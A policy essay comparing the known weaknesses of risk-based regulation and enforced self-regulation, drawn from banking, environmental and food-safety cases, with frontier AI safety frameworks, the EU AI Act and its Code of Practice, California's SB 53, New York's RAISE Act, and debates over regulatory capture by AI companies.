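# Known weaknesses of risk-based regulation and whether frontier AI safety frameworks share them

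## How risk-based regulation works and how AI rules use it

Risk-based regulation sets duties, inspections or enforcement in proportion to assessed risk. A food inspector who works this way visits a hospital kitchen more often than a sweet shop. A bank that lends to struggling companies has to fund itself with more of its owners' money than a bank that lends against houses. In enforced self-regulation, a related idea with a separate history, each firm writes its own rules, and a public authority can approve, check or enforce them. Governments often combine the two approaches.

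Rules for advanced artificial intelligence draw on both. Since September 2023, AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for testing their most capable models and matching safeguards to the danger they pose. A safeguard is any measure that lowers a model's risk, such as a filter against misuse. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that sort AI systems or companies into risk tiers, categories that decide which duties apply. Scholars have spent decades studying how older regimes in finance, environmental protection and health fail. AI rules reuse much of the design of those regimes, and the question is how many of the same faults they have.

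### The five elements

The usual description of risk-based regulation comes from Black and Baldwin's *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (2010). They wrote after the 2007–9 banking crisis, when many people thought that risk-based supervision had failed badly in Britain, and they wanted to refine the method rather than abandon it. They begin by observing that regulators have more rules than they can enforce in every firm at all times, so they have always enforced selectively. A risk-based framework makes those choices explicit and starts from the risks the regulator wants to manage, not from the rules.

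A risk-based framework has five elements. The regulator first sets its objectives, which define what it is trying to protect, such as depositors' savings or the water in a river. It then decides its risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk it is prepared to accept. It assesses how likely a harmful event is at each firm or activity and how bad it would be. It turns each assessment into a score. Finally, it allocates resources, chiefly for supervision, inspection and enforcement, according to the scores.

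Black and Baldwin insist that this procedure is not mechanical. Politicians, newspapers and the public may tolerate less risk than the regulator does, and political considerations often determine the regulator's risk appetite in the end. When regulators assess a firm, they usually look at inherent risk, which comes from the nature of the business (and, for a factory, its location), and at management and control, which includes the firm's compliance record. Good management can offset a dangerous line of work, but regulators differ in how much credit they give for it. They also differ in who does the assessment. In England and Ireland, firms often carry out the environmental assessment themselves, while the Portuguese regulator can hire a third party.

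Scores may be as coarse as high, medium and low, though the UK's Financial Services Authority, then the main British financial regulator, used fifteen categories. A numerical score can look precise even when the evidence behind it is weak, and Black and Baldwin warn that scores can hide the assessor's doubts. Regulators can estimate probabilities from records when accidents are frequent, but when accidents are rare they may face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that no data exist from which to estimate the odds. Few regulators record whether a firm's risk is rising or falling, though the Canadian banking supervisor requires its staff to do so. Inspectors also do not always follow the scores when deciding where to inspect.

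### Why governments adopted it

The most obvious reason for risk-based regulation is a shortage of inspectors, and Britain has the best-documented case. In 2004 the Chancellor asked Philip Hampton to find ways to cut the cost of inspections to business without lowering standards. Hampton's report, *Reducing administrative burdens* (2005), counted 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together carried out more than 3 million inspections a year. Of the national regulators, 31 had fewer than 100 staff, and 12 of those had fewer than 20. Only 36 of the 63 used any risk assessment.

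As a result, regulators put effort into the wrong places. In 2002–03 local trading standards officers made over 72,000 visits to premises they had classed as low-risk. They made 35,000 visits to high-risk premises and left 40 per cent of those premises unvisited. Hampton recommended that every regulator base its enforcement on comprehensive risk assessment and carry out no inspection without a reason.

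His leading example was the Environment Agency, whose inspectors had to visit every licensed waste site at least once a quarter and visited one pet cemetery eight times a year. After criticism from the National Audit Office in 2002, the agency began to assess sites by risk and cut its visits by a third, from 125,000 to 84,000. That figure measures the effort saved but not whether pollution rose or fell, which is harder to establish for any risk-based scheme. The government still accepted the general recommendation, and by the time Black and Baldwin wrote, UK regulators had a statutory duty to use risk-based frameworks in everything from data collection to sanctions.

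Scarcity is only part of the explanation, and *The Attractions of Risk-based Regulation* (Hutter, 2005) puts more emphasis on politics. During the 1980s and 1990s, British regulators faced repeated deregulation campaigns that accused them of burdening industry. They were also subject to new public management, a doctrine that public bodies should copy private management and account for every pound. Risk assessment came from business, looked objective, and gave officials a way to explain why they had visited one factory and not another.

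Hutter's survey of agency websites found that commitment to risk-based regulation was strongest in the UK and the United States, followed by Australia and Canada. It also found that much of continental Europe had adopted the approach piecemeal, and that German agencies hardly used the language of risk at all. She cautions that a website shows how an agency would like to appear. From early on, risk-based regulation was meant both to direct effort at the worst dangers and to defend regulators against the charge that they did too much.

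### A worked example from bank capital rules

Van der Heijden (2019), in *Risk governance and risk-based regulation*, a review of the academic literature, treats the method mainly as a way of allocating a regulator's resources according to levels of risk. Risk can also set the size of a duty that firms bear, and bank capital rules do this with unusual clarity. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, agrees minimum levels, which national authorities then turn into law. In simplified form:

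required capital = 8% × risk weight × loan

Under Basel II, the committee's 2004 accord, the standard risk weight was 100% for a loan to a company without a credit rating and 35% for an ordinary home mortgage. A bank therefore needed 8 million of capital for a 100 million loan to an unrated company (8% × 100% × 100 million), and 2.8 million for a mortgage book of the same size (8% × 35% × 100 million). These rules contain all five elements. The objective is a solvent bank, and the 8% reflects how much risk of failure the supervisors will accept. The type of borrower is used instead of a full assessment, the risk weight is the score, and the resource allocated according to that score is the bank's own capital instead of an inspector's time.

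A lower risk weight lets a bank lend more with the same capital. With 8 million of capital, it can lend 100 million at a weight of 100%, or about 286 million at 35%. Basel II let large banks, with their supervisor's permission, estimate the probability that a borrower would default and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would lose if they did. The committee's formula then converted these estimates into a capital requirement. The argument for the change was that banks knew their borrowers far better than any committee could, and they did. But the change also gave banks a reason to prefer low estimates, and some manipulated their models to get them.

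### Letting the firm write the rule

Enforced self-regulation lets firms write their own rules as well as measure their own risk, which Basel II already allowed. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed it as a remedy for corporate crime. He argued that government would never have enough inspectors, a shortage that later troubled Hampton too, and that industry's own inspectors could cover more and look more closely. In 1968 the American association of securities dealers inspected 45 per cent of its members. The following year the federal regulator surveyed 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association. At an Australian drug plant that Braithwaite visited, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the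 visit.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because they count visits and because Braithwaite described the drug companies with such inspection teams as the more reputable ones. He thought the basic weakness of voluntary self-regulation, in which no public authority backs the company's rules, was that a company able to police itself may not want to. He expected a voluntary programme to stop violations that cost the company money, many that cost it nothing, and perhaps a few profitable ones for the sake of staff discipline. Beyond that, he expected managers to ignore their inspectors.

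Under his remedy, the government compels each company to write rules that fit its own circumstances. After citizens' groups and other interested parties have had a chance to comment, a public agency either approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The agency may not approve rules that fall below minimum standards set by the legislature. The company then pays for its own independent compliance group, which does most of the inspecting, while government inspectors audit the group's independence and toughness. Firms too small to afford such a group get ordinary government inspection. If management overrules the compliance group, the group's director must report this to the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, just as if the state had written them.

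*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) later placed enforced self-regulation in a larger theory. It describes a pyramid of regulatory strategies, with cooperative methods at the base and more intrusive ones above. Enforced self-regulation sits between voluntary self-regulation and "command and control", in which government writes the detailed rules itself. Regulators can rely on cooperative methods if firms believe that regulators are able and willing to escalate. Without that belief, enforced self-regulation becomes more like voluntary self-regulation, whatever the statute provides.

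Management-based regulation is a wider category than Braithwaite's scheme, and the two are easy to confuse. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. Technology-based rules prescribe how the firm must act, such as which equipment to install. Performance-based rules set the result it must reach. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require the firm to identify hazards, decide how to control them and check that the controls work.

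Their clearest example is food safety. American meat and poultry plants must trace each stage of processing, find the points where they can control contamination, set a limit for each point, and record what they do when a limit is exceeded. Federal inspectors may examine the plan and its records, but a plant does not need their approval before it starts. It can later be found in violation if the plan falls short of federal requirements or if contaminated food leaves the plant.

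Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that management-based regulation resembles enforced self-regulation, and the two do overlap. Braithwaite's version is stricter because a public body ratifies the firm's rules, which sets a minimum standard for them, whereas ratification is optional in management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer think management-based regulation suits industries where firms differ greatly and government finds the results hard to monitor. They add that it leaves regulators with the awkward question of what counts as good management.

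### Inside a frontier safety framework

AI companies began writing their own rules before any legislature required it. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that helped invent the format. Companies revise these frameworks, and the wording below is from late 2025.

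A framework begins with a threat, meaning a plausible route from an AI model to severe harm. The most common threats are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automation of AI research itself, which could speed up the arrival of more dangerous models. For each threat, the company sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a decision on whether to proceed. OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without a human.

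The company then tests the model. Anthropic, for instance, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how much it helped novices, checking whether it could automate the acquisition of a pathogen, and giving it a public set of biology research questions. Such tests have to bring out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. When METR compared the twelve frameworks, only seven included a commitment to do this.

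If the model crosses a threshold, safeguards apply. Some, such as filters, limit what users can get out of the model. Others protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can run a copy without the filters.

The last step is deciding whether to develop or release the model. OpenAI commits not to release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. The frameworks differ considerably. Cohere's, for example, covers malicious software and discriminatory outputs and has no capability thresholds, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores, which most of the others avoid.

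The sequence follows Black and Baldwin's elements closely. The company's objective is to prevent a short list of severe harms, and phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" express its risk appetite. Threat analysis and testing make up the assessment, "High" and "Critical" are scores, and the safeguards are the resources that scale with them. The assessment is less complete than in the older regimes, because a capability threshold mostly measures hazard, meaning what a model could help somebody do. It accounts for the likelihood that anyone will do it only indirectly, through assumptions about who the novice or expert might be. Google DeepMind comes nearer to a full estimate of risk, because its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depends on the additional harm expected at severe scale.

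The larger difference is who makes the decisions. Even under Basel II, supervisors set the 8% minimum capital ratio for banks. An AI company with its own safety framework chooses which harms to cover, how much risk to accept, and which tests and safeguards to use, and then judges the outcome itself. On its own, a frontier safety framework is therefore voluntary self-regulation that takes a risk-based form. Whether it becomes more than that depends on the law around it.

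### What the laws add

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, argue that developers should keep much of this role under supervision. They recommend that legislators begin with broad principles, that regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies comply, and that government build up expertise so that specific rules can follow. They assume that risks from frontier AI change quickly, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that regulators know too little to write good detailed rules but can judge whether a company's own practices are adequate, and that developers' interests differ from the public's. Like Braithwaite, they reason that companies have superior knowledge but doubtful motives. Their argument depends mostly on close oversight, and they concede that stricter rules might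 be better if their assumptions fail.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the most thoroughly risk-based of the new laws. It bans some practices outright and places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these cover stand-alone uses in fields such as employment, education and migration, and AI inside products that already fall under safety law. Certain other uses carry lighter transparency duties. General-purpose models, which can serve almost any purpose, have their own tiers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington research institute, models trained with at least 10^23 arithmetic operations carry basic duties on technical documentation and copyright. Models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and smaller models designated by the EU's AI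 Office, also carry duties on model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. The Act calls the danger at this level "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. This differs from system-wide risk, which arises when many firms or systems interact.

The Digital Omnibus amendments to the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). They delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. ComplexDiscovery reported that oversight of general-purpose models kept its original date of 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) records that the amendments also added prohibited practices and widened the AI Office's enforcement role. They did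 not change the basic design, which AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, still describes as risk-based in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*.

The European scheme includes self-regulation through the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Act words its four top-tier duties broadly, and the Code supplies the detail. Companies that sign the Code must define tiers for each systemic risk they identify. According to the conditions METR quotes, the tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Companies therefore set their own tiers within public limits. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind companies that don't sign.

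California and New York built their laws around companies' own frameworks. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million (text in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These larger developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and internal use of their models. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of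 certain kinds. Developers may change their frameworks but must publish the new version within 30 days, with reasons. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has three notable differences from California's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, funded by the large developers. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California requires only a description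 of how it "approaches" them. A company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Both state laws are risk-based under the broader definition, because they impose duties in steps that are meant to track danger. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53 with risk-based statutes such as Colorado's, which attach duties to high-risk uses, and SB 53 does not regulate by use. The steps in both laws use revenue and a compute threshold (a boundary set by the number of operations used in training) as proxies for danger, and compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. The company does the finer grading by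 risk within its own framework.

Both laws are enforced self-regulation rather than voluntary promises, because a company that breaks its own published rules breaks the law. But they fall well short of what Braithwaite proposed. No agency has to approve a framework before it takes effect, and none can send it back as too weak. Neither statute sets a minimum level for the thresholds, so a company that promises little has little to comply with. The closest comparison is the food-safety plan, which also needs no prior approval. But a meat plant is held responsible for contaminated food as well as for a bad plan, while New York penalizes only missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework.

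### A test for inherited weaknesses

Resemblance of this kind proves little, because almost any two regimes look alike when described generally enough. A known weakness of risk-based regulation or enforced self-regulation counts as inherited only if an AI regime has the same design feature that produced the weakness elsewhere, the people inside it face the same incentive or gap in information, and there is at least one documented instance of the weakness in AI. If the first two conditions are met but nobody has yet shown a failure in AI, the weakness counts as a live exposure.

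Basel II shows why no single condition is enough. Its design let banks estimate the inputs to their own capital requirements, and they had an incentive to estimate low because doing so allowed them to lend more. If supervisors had been able to check every estimate easily, or if low estimates had brought no profit, the same design might have done little harm. Evidence that particular banks did understate their figures confirmed what had been only a plausible concern.

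For AI, the documented instance will often be the hardest part to supply. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The incident reports that companies send to California are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027. New York's equivalent is due from January 2028. A live exposure may therefore be a weakness that has caused no trouble so far, or one whose effects are recorded in reports that outsiders cannot read.

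## Who decides which risks count

Every risk-based regime depends on how it defines risk, including which harms count, how to measure them and how much of each is tolerable. All the later steps rely on this definition, so if it omits a harm, even good inspectors won't check companies for it.

OpenAI could drop persuasion from its voluntary framework, and Anthropic could change its risk categories, without having to convince any official. When a public body decides which risks count, companies have to influence it from outside. If their influence steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, the result is called regulatory capture.

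### Capture without bribes

In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, because it can keep out competitors and hold up prices. A few firms that each stand to gain a lot will organise to get it, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not. One of his examples was the American civil aviation regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the regulator was created in 1938.

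In Stigler's account, politicians want votes and money in return for favourable regulation. But an industry can shape a risk definition without giving anyone anything, because it usually holds the data on how its products fail and employs most of the people who can interpret them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a critique of hasty technology laws, describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and seek it from dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. The shortage of technical staff in public agencies makes this reliance hard to end. None of this requires anyone to be dishonest, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out in its case against a central AI regulator.

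Influence also depends on timing. A firm that talks to officials before they publish a first draft can affect what the draft is about, while those who respond to the public consultation mostly argue over its details.

The least visible route to regulatory capture is a shared outlook. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, James Kwak argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially. A bank supervisor who studied the same financial economics as the bankers may sincerely believe that the banks' models are the best measure of risk. To an outsider, that supervisor looks just like one who has taken good advice.

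Because honest advice and capture look similar, Carpenter and Moss proposed a demanding standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the volume that contains Kwak's chapter. Anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest was, in terms an opponent could dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry intended the shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. Showing only that a rule suits an industry does not meet any of these requirements.

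Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken rules or their enforcement. In Stigler's account, firms instead seek rules that burden their competitors. AI companies are accused of both, sometimes over the same proposal.

### What the banks won in Basel II

Ranjit Lall tried to show regulatory capture in bank capital rules in *From failure to failure* (2012). The Basel Committee had itself supplied a measure of the public interest in 1999, when it said that its new accord should at least maintain total capital in the banking system. But when American regulators had 26 banks calculate their requirements under the draft rules in 2004, the banks' total minimum capital fell by 15.5 per cent.

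Lall attributes the gap mainly to who reached the committee first. The Institute of International Finance, which represented the largest international banks, had personal ties to the committee and learned early what was on its agenda. It pressed for banks to use their own ratings of borrowers. The committee's 1999 paper relied mainly on outside credit ratings and raised the possibility of internal ratings for some sophisticated banks. By the 2001 draft, internal ratings had become a full alternative, with an advanced version that gave banks even more freedom. Smaller banks and banks in developing countries, which stood to lose ground to the large banks, objected after the committee had made its main choices. Lall's evidence is the order of events, the match between what the large banks asked for and what they got, and the effect on capital.

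Kevin Young reached a less damning conclusion in *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012), published in the same journal. He agreed that the banks had extensive access to the committee but found that this access often failed to produce influence. For example, the committee refused to let banks set capital with their own models of whole loan portfolios. It introduced a charge for operational risk, such as fraud and system failures, over their objections. It also multiplied the credit-risk figures from internal ratings by 1.06 to keep total capital up.

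The two studies conflict less than they seem, because Young studies lobbying efforts and Lall studies the outcome. A lobby can lose most of its requests and still win the one worth the most money, and internal ratings were worth a great deal. Lall has strong evidence of a shift in the banks' favour but weaker evidence that lobbying alone caused it. Many supervisors already thought that the old risk weights were crude and that modern banks measured risk better, so they might have chosen internal ratings with less prompting.

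Lall could use capital as a common unit to compare one draft with the next, but anyone studying AI has no such unit for how strict a safety rule is.

### The European Code, draft by draft

The closest equivalent to the Basel record in AI is the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, because the drafters published successive versions. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models and significantly affects matters such as health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. The drafters had to turn this definition into a list of risks that companies could work through.

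According to Euronews (2025), thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the Code of Practice from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that the Commission's AI Office selected the thirteen as chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise. Companies that build general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, before any draft existed. In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the European Commission justified this by saying that these companies were the Code's main addressees. That reason is sound, since a code is useless if the companies it covers cannot follow it, but the workshops also gave those companies the early access that Lall thought decisive in Basel.

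The list of risks that every signatory had to assess shrank as the drafting went on.

| Version | Risks every signatory had to assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list |
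| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Within a wider search that companies must carry out |

The dispute arose over the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT, a digital rights organisation, objected that discrimination and privacy had been moved to an optional list, although the Act's recitals name harmful bias as an example of the risks it is meant to address. CAIDP, an AI policy group that took part in three of the four working groups, complained that the draft had also made assessing threats to democratic processes optional.

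5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025) points out that outside assessors would examine only the risks that a company had chosen to identify. It adds that if a business building on a model asked for information about an optional risk, the company could answer that it had not selected that risk. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested, and the letter cites a report by the news service MLex of their "great concern". They objected on constitutional as well as practical grounds, arguing that a voluntary code should not narrow a law that legislators had already agreed.

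The case for the third draft rests on the Act's definition of systemic risk. If such a risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, discrimination fits badly, because a much weaker model can also reject job applicants unfairly. CDT called this interpretation too narrow, but it isn't absurd. The drafters responded partly with more consultation. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promised improvements based on feedback in the final round, and the European Commission announced that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models.

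The final text made a partial concession. It names five broad types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), and companies must look for systemic risks across all five as well as assess the four specified ones. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this a compromise and notes that the specified list barely mentions fundamental rights, with only a limited reference under harmful manipulation. A company must therefore consider whether its model creates a systemic risk of discrimination, but it makes that judgement itself, whereas it must always treat biological weapons as a systemic risk.

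#### Did the companies cause it?

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded from interviews and lobby papers that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules, Euronews reported. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta attacked the second draft of the code as "regulatory overreach". The third draft had a shorter list of risks. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

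Carpenter and Moss's standard is useful for sorting this evidence. The Act's recitals state the public interest, though the Act's own definition makes that statement contestable. The list got shorter in a way that spared companies work. At least one company intended to weaken the Code and acted on that intention.

The timing fits, but a link between that action and this particular change is missing. The risks that stayed on the list also count against the simple explanation that companies controlled the outcome. Testing whether a model could help to make a biological weapon is difficult and expensive, so a company that only wanted less work would have had more reason to remove that duty than the one on discrimination. The result also matches the priorities of researchers who worry most about catastrophe, and some of the chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, were such researchers. Kwak's mechanism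 might therefore apply, but the shared outlook could just as well be a scientific community's as an industry's.

Companies also disagreed with one another. Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models, objected to the selected risks from the other direction in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft. It wanted attention to more immediate concerns and said it had criticised the list since the first draft. Meta refused to sign the final Code. The final risk list was broader than the third draft's, even though Nemitz and Oueslati thought American influence was at its height in the last months of drafting.

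The Code's design makes it vulnerable to capture, companies have an incentive to capture it, and the largest ones had early access during drafting. There is also a documented shift towards their interests, but the public record does not prove that they caused it, so capture has not been established.

### What experts say and what companies cite

Before the Code existed, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how regulatory capture might happen in the United States (*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, 2024). Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the capture of academic research, nine the management of information, and seven cultural capture through the status of people in the industry. The experts mainly feared that the United States would have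 no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

These numbers show how many experts named a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. They also predate every existing American law on frontier AI. But the emphasis on agenda-setting agrees with the older literature and recurs in later work. *Brainrot* (2026), for example, argues that company-led initiatives and technical publications do much to set the priorities of AI safety, while harms such as deskilling and addiction are overlooked.

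Newer work has begun to test individual channels. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined a well-documented one, the written comments that American federal agencies invite on proposed rules and policy questions. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, then used language models to extract and classify the evidence each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, business comments should have contained more of it than other comments.

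Tran and colleagues found that, for public comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence overall, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Every type of commenter cited its own work, though a small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of all self-citations. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone.

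A company that describes unpublished test results without a citation would score low on Tran and colleagues' measure, even though officials may want those results most. The measure also leaves out reports that commenters attached as supplements. The findings weaken the claim that industry wins by overwhelming agencies with information, but they don't rule out influence through other routes, such as a private meeting six months before the agency asks for comments.

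### Who would set the hazard levels in the United States

Such early meetings are now part of American AI policy. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator. FINRA succeeded the securities dealers' association that Braithwaite used as an example. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a September 2026 CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment.

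Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Hassabis's plan with those of two other chief executives. Hassabis wants industry to pay for the body and the federal government to oversee it. The body would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from the first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, all three want a single body to set standards and certify compliance.

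An industry body could build on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include all three companies. The Forum already has a mandate to identify best practices and support the development of standards. The federal government has also encouraged companies to organise themselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes a voluntary document from the White House and leading companies that sets out a path towards self-regulation, and welcomes much of it.

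Lall's account of Basel shows the danger of letting an industry-funded body write the first tests, since that body also decides which abilities the tests measure. An agency that takes over later will inherit the tests, along with years of results that nobody wants to make obsolete. Strict federal oversight from the beginning might prevent this. The companies were still discussing the body in September, so it has no conduct to judge yet.

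Opponents want the state to decide which risks count. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's AI rules, starting with the definition of harms and acceptable risks.

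*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) is the most developed alternative. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The scheme is based on the energy department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then test whether a model's safeguards matched its hazard level.

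This would take the definition away from companies but hardly change what it covers. The hazard levels would apply to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the examiners would deal only with national security. Companies' own frameworks concentrate on much the same dangers. Discrimination, which European civil society groups fought to keep in the Code, does not appear. A government that writes its own list of risks can therefore still end up with the industry's list. The overlap could mean that these really are the worst dangers, or that officials and companies have come to think alike.

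Governments can also influence which risks companies count. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, almost exactly the figures in California's SB 53. It also covers the Code's category of systemic risk. The most likely explanation is that legislation widened OpenAI's definition of risk.

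### People who change employers

California's law also shows how small the circle of experts is. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It advises on matters such as which companies the rules should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Its footnotes disclose the jobs contributors took afterward. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports.

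Staff moves do not prove influence. The contributors worked in a large group, alongside people who went to a funder or stayed in research, and one of the moves was to the regulator's side. Showing capture would require evidence that advice changed in a company's favour because a contributor wanted a job there. Research on finance gives a reason not to assume this. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) studied lawyers at the American securities regulator. It found that those who later left for private law firms had, on balance, enforced the rules more aggressively, apparently because a reputation for toughness and skill helped them get hired more than leniency would have.

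The worry about a shared outlook is harder to dismiss. When the same few dozen people advise the state, write the guidance and staff the companies, they may agree on what counts as a serious risk before any of them changes jobs. Karpf's cruder worry, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is about hiring. He expects evaluators who have desks at Anthropic and earn far less than its employees to apply for jobs there eventually.

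### Too weak or too strict

The Meta paper supports the charge that companies keep rules weak, and so does a more surprising case involving Anthropic. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company called for governments to have authority to block risky models. By October, Anthropic had reportedly shown American lawmakers a draft bill that limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics said the draft let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). A regulator with strong powers may rarely be able to use them if the law defines risk narrowly enough.

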